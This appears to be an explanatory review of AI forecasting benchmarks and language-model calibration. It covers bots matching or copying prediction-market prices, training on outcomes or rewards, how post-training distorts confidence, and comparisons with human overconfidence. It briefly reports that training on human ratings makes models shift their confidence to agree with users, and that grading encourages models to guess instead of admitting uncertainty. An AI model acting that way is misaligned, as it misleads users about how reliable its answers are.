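In the spring tournament, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots couldn't copy them, but they could still look up market prices elsewhere. A close result on these questions therefore shows that the bots can match professionals, but the weight test is still needed to show whether the bots' forecasts add any information to the professionals' forecasts.

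AI has also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to both people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes led the contest and bots held five of the top ten places. The following month, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the cup for the first time. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, warns that such tournaments are closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests.

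### The score for copying the price

Matching superforecasters is a separate matter from improving on the market. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether forecasters improve on the market, using 423,396 resolved market forecasts from ForecastBench. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after correction for multiple tests.

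The correction matters because luck alone will make some entries appear to beat the market. Dominus estimated that 90 entries might have no real advantage or disadvantage, and that about two of them would pass an ordinary test by chance. The only two entries that clearly passed were Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017).

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled Cassi out because it topped the leaderboard, and it got there largely through the same forecasts used in the analysis.

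The scoring compares forecasts with the price on the day they were due, although Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price the forecasters had received, which was ten days older. On questions where both prices are available, the newer one was slightly more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. The count of 442 therefore comes from a slightly harder test than a comparison with the price in the prompt.

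Dominus also calculates what a pure copier would score. ForecastBench reports results as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and always answering 50% gets 50. ForecastBench first adjusts the Brier score for how hard the questions were, so that scores on different sets of questions can be compared. On that scale, these were the results in August 2026:

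| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, no price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price in the prompt | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from 30 pairs of runs in which the same models answered the same questions with and without the price. Without it, they did little better than always answering 50%. Seeing the price raised their typical score by about 16 points, but they would have scored higher by submitting it unchanged. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than the copier. A model that scored 68 might look like a good forecaster to a reader who didn't know that the copier scored 70.93.

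These results do not show how any system makes its forecasts. A forecast close to the market price might come from the price in the prompt, a newer price the system looked up, or independent work that reached a similar number. Outside companies do not publish their prompts, and the paired runs covered only ForecastBench's own models. Dominus counts a forecast as a copy if it is within half a point of the price. Half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and on those a competent forecaster would often be close to the price without seeing it.

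The superforecasters also had the market price for all 90 of their market questions, and some used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their score therefore also measures what they added to the price, and it is based on only 57 resolved questions.

Comparisons across dates can also mislead. The superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The scale shifted because the average question in the pool became harder for the market.

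### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections don't depend on that interest.

The company's first objection is that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters usually discuss questions and revise their answers. The company also cites experiments in which teams did better than individuals. This is a good reason to think the benchmark understates what superforecasters can do. The Metaculus results address part of the objection, because its professionals are forecasting now and could talk to each other in the spring tournament, where the bots came close to matching them.

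The company also says professionals have led the bots by a large margin in all of Metaculus's tournaments. That was true in the first half of 2025, but not in 2026.

Good Judgment's other main objection is that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or restate market prices. It points to the correlation of 0.994, but that figure is for GPT-4.5, not Cassi. A more relevant example is a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market, and it explained that for one forecast it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one success at 100% is weak evidence, since the market's forecast was also close to right.

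Good Judgment adds that language models have not matched superforecasters in its own client work, though it says this sample is small. It also doubts that the questions test what clients need. Some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are easy to approach with existing statistics.

### Why using a price isn't the same as imitating people

A good forecaster should use a good market price, because it combines information from many people who lose money when they are wrong. The prediction account therefore also implies that a model will stay close to the price, at least where the market is reliable.

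Copying a market price doesn't require reasoning like the traders who set it, since a one-line program could do it. A model might also reason through the news much as a person would and still reach a forecast far from the market price. GPT-4.5's results show that its forecasts depended on human judgement, but they are poor evidence of how it reasons when it has no price to copy.

A more useful test would vary how reliable the price is. The tester could give a model the same 70% price twice, once from a market with thousands of traders and once from a market with five. A model that treats the price as evidence should move further from it in the second case, since Tiwari and colleagues found that outside forecasts left more room for correction when fewer people took part. A model that only repeats the number in its prompt would write 70% both times. Giving people the same two cases would show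 whether the model adjusts as they do.

A model that adds nothing to the crowd's forecasts may still be forecasting independently, because both may lack the same information. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. By September AI had solved one. The AI forecasters may have learned people's scepticism or reached the same low number from the same past record.

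### Training on what happened

In the 2023 discussion, Sune objected that a model's written "70%" could be right only if the percentages people write down are right. That holds for a model trained only to predict text, but developers can also train a model on whether events happened.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* did this with a reasoning model of 14 billion weights. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes the reward, where p is the model's forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

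Reward = −(p − y)²

This reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, and it depends only on the forecast and the outcome, not on what people would say. If an event's true chance is q, the expected reward for a forecast of p is −[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²], which is highest when p = q. For an event with a 70% chance, the expected reward is −0.21 for a forecast of 70%, −0.25 for 90% and −0.30 for 100%.

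Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, report that a model of this size matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes improves Brier scores by 5% to 10%. These gains do not show that a model's forecasts contain information missing from the market price. To test that, the tester still has to estimate how much weight the model's forecast should get when combined with the price.

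Later projects extended the method. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model searches the web, forecasts real events and is rewarded once the outcomes are known. The researchers tested it on the same 500 questions after each of eight days of training, and its accuracy generally improved. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents on forecasts of the same event made on several dates, using only information that was public on each date. It also describes OpenForecaster, which trains on a larger scale with questions written from news stories. Such questions need checking because they can contain clues to their own answers, as Paleka and colleagues found in similar sets.

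Training on outcomes can also make a model overconfident. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns that forecasts may drift towards 0% or 100% if training goes on too long. One possible cause is GRPO, a common training method that collects several forecasts for the same question and rewards those that score better than the group's average. The standard version then divides the rewards by their spread. *AlphaBet* cites a finding by Bereket and Leskovec that this division can cause overconfidence when outcomes are partly random.

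If a model correctly forecasts a 70% chance, raising the forecast slightly increases the reward at a rate of 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6 when the event happens and reduces it at a rate of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 when it doesn't. These effects cancel on average, since 0.7 × 0.6 and 0.3 × 1.4 are both 0.42, so the forecast stays at 70%. Dividing by the spread of the rewards makes the two effects about the same size. The forecast then moves up 70% of the time and down by about as much 30% of the time, so it keeps rising towards 100%.

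Developers could instead reward a model for matching the market price rather than for predicting single outcomes. Xu et al. describe this choice as a tradeoff between variance and bias. A price is a less noisy target than a single outcome, but it includes the crowd's mistakes, so this reward would directly train a model to imitate human forecasts. However, a model rewarded on single outcomes may learn to produce arguments that make whatever happened look inevitable.

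A model trained on outcomes can therefore give probabilities that depend little on how people express confidence, even if its reasoning still relies on steps from human writing.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, for example how likely a recession is if a certain party wins the next election. Prediction markets rarely offer bets on such questions, partly because they have to refund the bets when the condition isn't met. A model therefore seldom has a market price to copy when it answers one.

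Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The models did not seem to fully understand what the conditional questions meant. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions and would improve gradually. They were preparing a new benchmark, with results expected within months.

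The drop is consistent with models relying on human forecasts where they can find them, but misunderstanding the question would also cause it. Comparing conditional questions with ordinary questions that also have no market price would help distinguish these explanations.

A tester can catch some misunderstandings before any outcome is known, because the answers have to fit together:

P(recession) = P(recession if the party wins) × P(win) + P(recession if it loses) × P(loss)

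Suppose a model gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election, and puts the chance of a recession at 30% if the party wins and 20% if it loses. These answers imply an overall chance of a recession of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 26%. If the model gives 40% when asked directly, at least one of its answers is wrong.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not identify a cause. A weak economy might help the party win and also lead to a recession, so recessions could be more common after its victories even if its policies had no effect. Checking a causal forecast requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. The institute is trying to find this out in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play from there many times.

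## Why text prediction can produce calibration, and what later training does to it

A quiz book prints its answers without any sign of doubt. A base model trained on thousands of quizzes cannot store every answer, so it will still be unsure of many and divide its probability among several candidates. If the answers it gives 70% probability turn out to be the printed ones only 60% of the time, its training penalty is higher than if it had given them 60%. Training can therefore push the model's probabilities towards how often its answers are correct, even if the people who wrote the quizzes never expressed any confidence or were bad at judging it.

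This explains fairly easily why GPT-4's token probabilities matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before post-training, since the whole answer to such a question is one token. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger base models were better calibrated on these questions. Calibration on free-form answers is harder to explain, because next-token training never adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer.

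### Grouping answers by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple define a function B that takes a question and a reply and assigns the reply to a class. For example, replies that name Paris go into one class and replies that name Rome go into another. For maths questions, B can be a simple program that extracts the final answer. For trivia, a second language model extracts a short answer from each reply and groups answers with the same meaning.

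If P(z | x) is the probability that the model writes reply z to question x, the probability of class k is

π(k) = Σ P(z | x), summed over every reply z for which B(x, z) = k

The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. A tester can estimate this probability as the sampled-answer confidence of the most common answer. Calibration here means that the confidence agrees with how often answers at that confidence match the reference answers.

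### Why miscalibration leaves an easy saving

Suppose that a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could multiply the probability of every reply in its top class by 0.643, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Its confidence would fall to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%, and the part of the training penalty that depends on the class would fall too:

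Before: −0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696

After: −0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.673

The model could reduce its loss this way without learning any new facts. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model should already have made such easy improvements, because its training consists of finding them.

Their bounds imply that correcting an average calibration error of e can reduce the loss by at least 2e². For an error of 10 percentage points, the reduction is at least 0.02, close to the 0.023 in the example. For an error of 1 point, it may be only about 0.0002, so training may do little to correct it.

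The difficulty is that a model writes one token at a time and has no dial for "all replies that mean Paris". To lower the probability of that class, it has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

1 + (s − 1) × g

and then rescale. Here s is the factor for the whole class (0.643 in the example), and g is the chance that the reply will end up in the top class if this token comes next. The token "Paris" has a g of 1, so after rescaling its probability falls by a seventh. "Lyon" has a g of 0, and its probability rises by a third. "The" might begin a sentence about any city, so its g is 0.7, the same as the overall confidence, and its probability does not change. The correction comes later in that sentence, when the model names the city.

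A model can make this correction only if it can estimate g at every point, including before the first token, when g is its overall confidence. It must predict how likely it is to give each answer, but it doesn't have to identify the right one.

### What the proofs cover

The full argument has three steps, with different amounts of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss | A full proof |
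| Training leaves no saving that the model could easily learn to make | An assumption, backed by a proof of a similar result for a simplified form of training |
| The corrections are easy to learn if the model can foresee the distribution of its own answers | A proof that a small addition to the network could compute them, but no proof that training would find it |

A comparison with image classifiers, some of which are severely overconfident, makes the assumption about training somewhat more plausible. Developers of image classifiers often keep training as long as accuracy improves, even while the loss on new images is rising. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises, so they are more likely to get a model whose loss can't easily be reduced further.

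Strictly speaking, the theory also assumes that the model was trained on exactly the kind of data used in the test, but a base model tested on trivia was not trained only on trivia. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the training text is so varied that a model behaves as if it had been trained on each kind of question, provided it can identify which kind it is given.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a simpler version of the argument. They take all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability and ask whether scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. If it would, the model is not fully trained. This establishes calibration at only one threshold, a much weaker property, but it is enough to show that a calibrated model can still make things up. A model cannot work out facts that follow no pattern, such as an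 obscure person's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Each reply looked certain, but their disagreement correctly indicated that the model did not know.

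A tester can also check directly whether correcting a model's probabilities would lower its loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that fits a correction using only those probabilities, without changing the model. It then measures how much the correction lowers the loss on new text. Any reduction proves at least that much miscalibration, but a small reduction doesn't rule out more, because a better correction might exist. Networks may also make corrections of their own. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi found in *Calibration Across Layers* that several open models adjusted their confidence in their later layers while answering MMLU questions.

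### Testing base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They took questions from GSM8K (school maths), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (deliberately hard factual questions). They compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, and asked each kind to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for maths only, with step-by-step reasoning.

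Each prompt included five examples in the required style. The researchers sampled 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1, for up to 10,000 questions per dataset. They ran more than 650 evaluations and scored them with a smoothed version of expected calibration error.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion weights. The other four combinations were unreliable. These are the errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2:

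| Model and answer style | 4 billion weights | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, word or phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, step by step | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, word or phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, step by step | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

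The calibration errors near 0.95 may reflect a problem with the format of the models' short replies. An overconfident model's calibration error cannot be larger than the share of questions it gets wrong, so these models must have been almost certain and almost always wrong, which would be strange. The errors for full-sentence replies are a safer guide, and they are still at least 16 times those of the base models. However, the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models had smaller errors than the base models when they reasoned step by step.

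More capable base models were no better calibrated on these tests, unlike in the earlier multiple-choice results. The theory does not explicitly depend on a model's size or ability. A weak model that is often wrong can still be calibrated if its confidence is correspondingly low.

### Why step-by-step answers break the match

The extra work a model does on a long maths problem improves its answer but also makes that answer harder to predict. The model usually cannot predict its final answer before it starts, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration.

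Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident, not overconfident as one might expect. In an invented example, 30 of 50 solutions to a question reach the same correct answer and the other 20 make different mistakes. The confidence is 60%, but the most common answer to questions like this is almost always right. Choosing the most common answer removes scattered errors, as low temperature did in the chess models. If the tester graded each solution separately, 60% would be right, which would match the confidence. The size of the calibration error therefore depends partly on grading only the most common answer.

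Nakkiran and colleagues also measured how well models could predict their own answers. They added a small trainable component to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to give, straight after a GSM8K question, the final answers that the original model tended to reach. The component did badly when models answered step by step and when the smallest model answered in sentences, and calibration errors were also large in these cases. This check doesn't require an answer key, so a tester could use it to predict where a model will be calibrated before grading anything. However, the evidence covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset, and the correlation does not prove that a model is calibrated because it can predict its own answers.

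### Matching the text and matching the world

For sampled answers, these results favour the prediction account over the view that models copy human confidence. The calibration comes from how often the model's answers match the reference answers, and a model can learn that match from text that never mentions confidence. The results do not rule out memorisation, because many of the trivia answers probably appear in the training text, and a model that recalls some answers and is unsure of others can also be calibrated.

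The argument also has a weakness, because training compares the model's answer with whatever comes next in the text, even when the text is wrong. Trivia datasets hide this problem because the text is right on most trivia questions. Suppose that 80 of every 100 texts about broken mirrors say that breaking one brings bad luck (an invented figure). A base model that gives this answer 80% of the time matches the text perfectly, and a tester who took reference answers from similar text would find it well calibrated, even though it is 80% confident in a false claim.

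Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its answers do not follow the pattern of the training text. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors that base models learn from text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This training can therefore make a model more truthful while making its probabilities less accurate.

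The theory also helps explain why good calibration of this kind does not extend to a written percentage. B can be any grouping of replies, so a tester could group them by the number they contain. If the model meets the theory's conditions, it will write "90%" about as often as the text contains "90%" in that position, regardless of how often such claims are true.

### Training for reward

Reward training changes what the best set of probabilities is. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. If the model gives A with probability q, the next-token penalty is lowest at q = 0.6. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has a different maximum:

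Expected reward = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1, so the model should always answer A. All 50 sampled replies will then agree, and the tester will measure a confidence of 100% on an answer that is right 60% of the time. The model is no less informed than before, but its answers no longer vary in a way that shows its uncertainty. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) confirms that, in practice, training for reward can put much of a model's probability on a single output.

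Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on chosen examples, keeps the next-token penalty. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning should therefore preserve calibration, while reward training should damage it. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. The third had also been trained with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. In their 2026 conference abstract, they write that instruction-tuning procedures in general break calibration, which is a broader claim than this comparison supports.

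The details of the training method can add to the problem. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) examines GRPO, which compares several responses to the same question and gives every token in a response the same credit, whether or not it contributed to the result. In the experiments, token probabilities rose towards certainty even in responses that were still wrong.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviews evidence that training on human ratings can also make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were more confident in an answer when the chat format presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The researchers could reduce this overconfidence without retraining the models, which suggests that some better-calibrated information survived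 post-training.

Kalai and colleagues add that the way developers grade models encourages guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average if it guesses and 0 if it admits uncertainty, so developers who select for high scores select for guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

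### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also reward the written number itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked a model for an answer and a confidence q, and used this reward, where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not:

Reward = y − (q − y)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score. If it were the whole reward, a model could get the best possible score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and writing "0%". With both terms, an answer that has a chance p of being right earns the most when q = p, and its expected reward is then p². An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average and a deliberately wrong one earns 0, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its chance honestly. With a logarithmic penalty instead, the expected reward for the 60% answer would be −0.07, which is less than the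 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model's written confidence on the same task and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Calibration error, other datasets |
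|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the same base model and found that base models' sampled answers were nearly always well calibrated. The error of 0.53 therefore shows how much the confidence a model writes as a number can differ from the confidence measured by sampling its answers. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and prompts.

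The reward for correctness made the model more accurate on the training task but no better at judging its own answers. Its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but a model that always writes "100%" and is right 63% of the time would have exactly the same error. The model's Brier score was also 0.37, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On the other datasets, where its accuracy hardly changed, its calibration got worse.

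The gain from the combined reward did not come mainly from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Giving the correctness-trained model the same instructions to analyse its doubts reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

Other experiments found effects in the same direction. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small Qwen and Gemma models. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence, and a Brier reward produced good calibration on maths questions. Findings differ more on how much training for calibration reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues reported a loss of about one point on their main task, whereas *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) concludes that methods which train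 answers and confidence together noticeably reduce performance on maths.

These improvements transfer poorly to new kinds of question. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports that training with a Brier reward on trivia questions cut calibration error on trivia from 0.42 to 0.16. On school maths, which the training did not include, the error stayed at about 0.32 to 0.33. The model did get better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.67, but its overall level of confidence was still wrong. Damani and colleagues also found that, on new datasets, their model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

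The numbers a model writes before this training also limit what the training can teach. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model learns only from the confidence values it produces during training. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, but the model only ever writes "80%" or "90%". The average Brier penalty is 0.46 for 80% and 0.57 for 90%, so training will favour 80%. The penalty for 30% would be 0.21, but the model never writes that number. If its initial preference for high numbers came from human writing, some of that preference could remain even after training with a reward that depends only on whether the answers are right.

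## Comparing a model's confidence with human confidence

To find out whether a model's confidence comes from people, a tester needs to know how people judge their own answers. Psychologists have measured this for decades and found that people are usually too sure. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe typical results in which people were right about 60% of the time when they gave an answer a 70% chance of being correct, and about 75% when they gave it a 90% chance. Answers they called certain were wrong about 20% of the time, yet people were willing to bet money on them.

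Human overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were overconfident on sets of two-option questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. The pattern reverses when people compare themselves with others. According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, people underestimate their scores on easy tasks but overrate themselves relative to others, and do the reverse on hard tasks.

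People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. When they are 90% sure that each range contains the right number, far fewer than 90% of the ranges do. They also prefer round numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people treat multiples of 5 as round and use them for simplicity, or to signal that they don't know the exact value.

### How the same patterns arise without copying

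A judge with no human habits could show most of these patterns. Suppose a judge knows the exact chance of being right, but random noise adds or subtracts 10 percentage points when the judge writes it down. Confidence on a two-option question can't go below 50% or above 100%, so if the true chance is 50%, the judge writes 60% half the time and 50% the other half, for an average of 55%. If the true chance is 100%, the average is 95% for the same reason. The judge therefore looks overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest.

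The way researchers calculate overconfidence adds to the effect. They subtract the share of right answers from average confidence, so luck in the answers changes both how hard the questions look and how overconfident people look. For example, if people are 75% sure and would be right 75% of the time in the long run, a set of questions on which they happen to score 70% looks hard and shows 5 points of overconfidence. A set on which they happen to score 80% looks easy and shows 5 points of underconfidence. A tester can avoid this by measuring difficulty on half of the answers and overconfidence on the other half.

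Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, estimated how much of the human effect these two causes explain. In 17 of their own datasets, overconfidence rose by 0.63 points for every point that accuracy fell. After they corrected for both causes, the rise was 0.20 points, and the uncertainty range included zero.

They also found that overconfidence depended on how researchers chose the questions. In 95 datasets without random selection, people's average confidence was 73% and their accuracy was 64%. In 35 datasets with questions drawn at random from a defined set, such as all large German cities, average confidence was again 73% but accuracy was 72%. Benchmark writers often look for questions that models get wrong, so a model can appear overconfident on a benchmark even if its confidence would match its accuracy on a random sample.

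Merkle (2009, *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*) concluded from a mathematical analysis that all types of judges show the hard-easy effect in almost all cases. Finding it in a model is therefore very weak evidence that the model copies people.

Ranges can also be too narrow without any copying. Suppose a judge knows that a quantity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, but the judge's estimate of the average is off by a random error with the same standard deviation. If the judge ignores that error, the judge's 90% ranges will contain the right number only about 76% of the time.

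Noise and missing knowledge don't easily explain why a judge would prefer a round number like 85% to 84%. A model that rounds has probably learned a human convention for writing numbers. It could still be well calibrated, because rounding to the nearest 5% changes a number by at most 2.5 percentage points.

### Easy and hard questions

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o with human results that Don Moore and Paul Healy published in 2008. The models answered science questions in groups of ten, at high school, college and expert level. Xu's team used a separate prompt to ask each model how many of the ten it could answer correctly, because they suspected that producing the answers makes a model more confident.

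The models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. Of the three models, GPT-4o's confidence changed the most, falling from 99% on high school biology to 51% on expert chemistry, while its accuracy fell from 95% to 38%. When it answered the questions and estimated its score in the same prompt, its confidence fell only from almost 100% to 69%.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models respond less to difficulty than people do because a different mechanism is at work. The evidence for this is limited because Moore and Healy's questions were not available and the models answered different ones. Crude imitation could also produce a weak response to difficulty. A model that had learned only that people usually write high percentages would write them however difficult the question was.

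Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a pattern that looks more human. They tested 11 models on six sets of questions. They designed one set, LifeEval, to vary the difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same. A prompt might describe an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and estimates the chance that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

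The researchers calculated the true chance from US government life tables, so luck does not affect the accuracy figures, although noise at the ends of the scale still could. When the guess had to be within 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. Within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. The models were too sure of narrow ranges, as people are, but not sure enough of wide ones. Because LifeEval fixes the width of the range, it doesn't show what range a model would choose if it had to be 90% sure.

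Reasoning models and ordinary chat models differ greatly, which the averages don't show. A question's difficulty here is 100% minus the chance that the best possible guess is right.

| LifeEval results | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true chance | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Extra overconfidence for each 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |
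| Confidence written as a multiple of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

If a model's confidence did not change with difficulty, its overconfidence would rise by about 10 points for each 10-point rise in difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 came very close to this rate, while DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence rose by only 0.5 points. Models also differed in how often they rounded their confidence. Among the reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a multiple of 5% in 98.8% of its replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 18.0%. The researchers had token probabilities for three models, and fewer than 1% of those probabilities were multiples of 5%, so the rounding appears only in the number the model writes.

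Some of the reasoning models may have done well by recalling the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning for this, and it found strong evidence in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's replies and 71.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The hard-easy effect remained in the replies with no such evidence, but there were only 45 of these from DeepSeek-R1 and 35 from Gemini. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test because 692 of its 751 replies showed no sign of the tables. In those replies, its overconfidence rose by only 1.8 points for each 10 points of difficulty.

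The two papers agree more than their summaries suggest. If confidence changes too little with difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and, unless it is high on all questions, too low on easy ones. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports the same tendency in 12 models, all of which were more overconfident on hard tasks than on standard ones.

The papers' results differ mainly on easy questions, and the choice of models explains only part of this. Xu and colleagues tested no reasoning models, but both groups tested GPT-4o. Xu's group found it overconfident at every level, even on high school biology. Michael and colleagues found it slightly underconfident on SciQ, a set of easy science questions, with 92% confidence and 97% accuracy. Michael's group asked for some reasoning and a probability for each option, whereas Xu's group asked for a score out of ten with no explanation. Either the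 prompts or the questions could explain the difference.

Greater accuracy does not guarantee better-calibrated confidence in newer models either. When ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models in *ConfidenceBench*, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

### Personas that change confidence but not accuracy

Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer as a person of a particular race, gender and age. They had each model answer ten questions in one prompt and estimate how many it could get right in another, with the same description in both. The descriptions affected confidence but hardly affected accuracy. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet were less confident as women than as men or non-binary people, and less confident as people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than as people in between. GPT-4o's confidence barely changed. The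 paper contradicts itself on race, describing Asian personas as the most confident in one place and as underconfident in another.

This is strong evidence that the model imitates people when it states its confidence, because the questions and the model stayed the same. The change cannot be explained by some questions being hard for both people and models, and a model whose confidence followed its accuracy would have given the same number each time. The model most likely learned to link gender with confidence from what people have written about men and women.

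The models may have reproduced a stereotype of how confident women and older people are, rather than matching those groups' actual confidence. To find out, a tester would need to give real women and older people the same questions. The result also does not show how much human writing affects a model's confidence when the prompt assigns no persona.

A similar experiment with experts and laypeople is less convincing. The models reported higher confidence for experts than for laypeople, although they answered with similar accuracy in both roles. But they reported confidence by estimating how many questions a person called "A", described as an expert or a layperson, could answer. A good forecaster would also expect the expert to score higher. The models erred by continuing to answer well when told to answer as a layperson.

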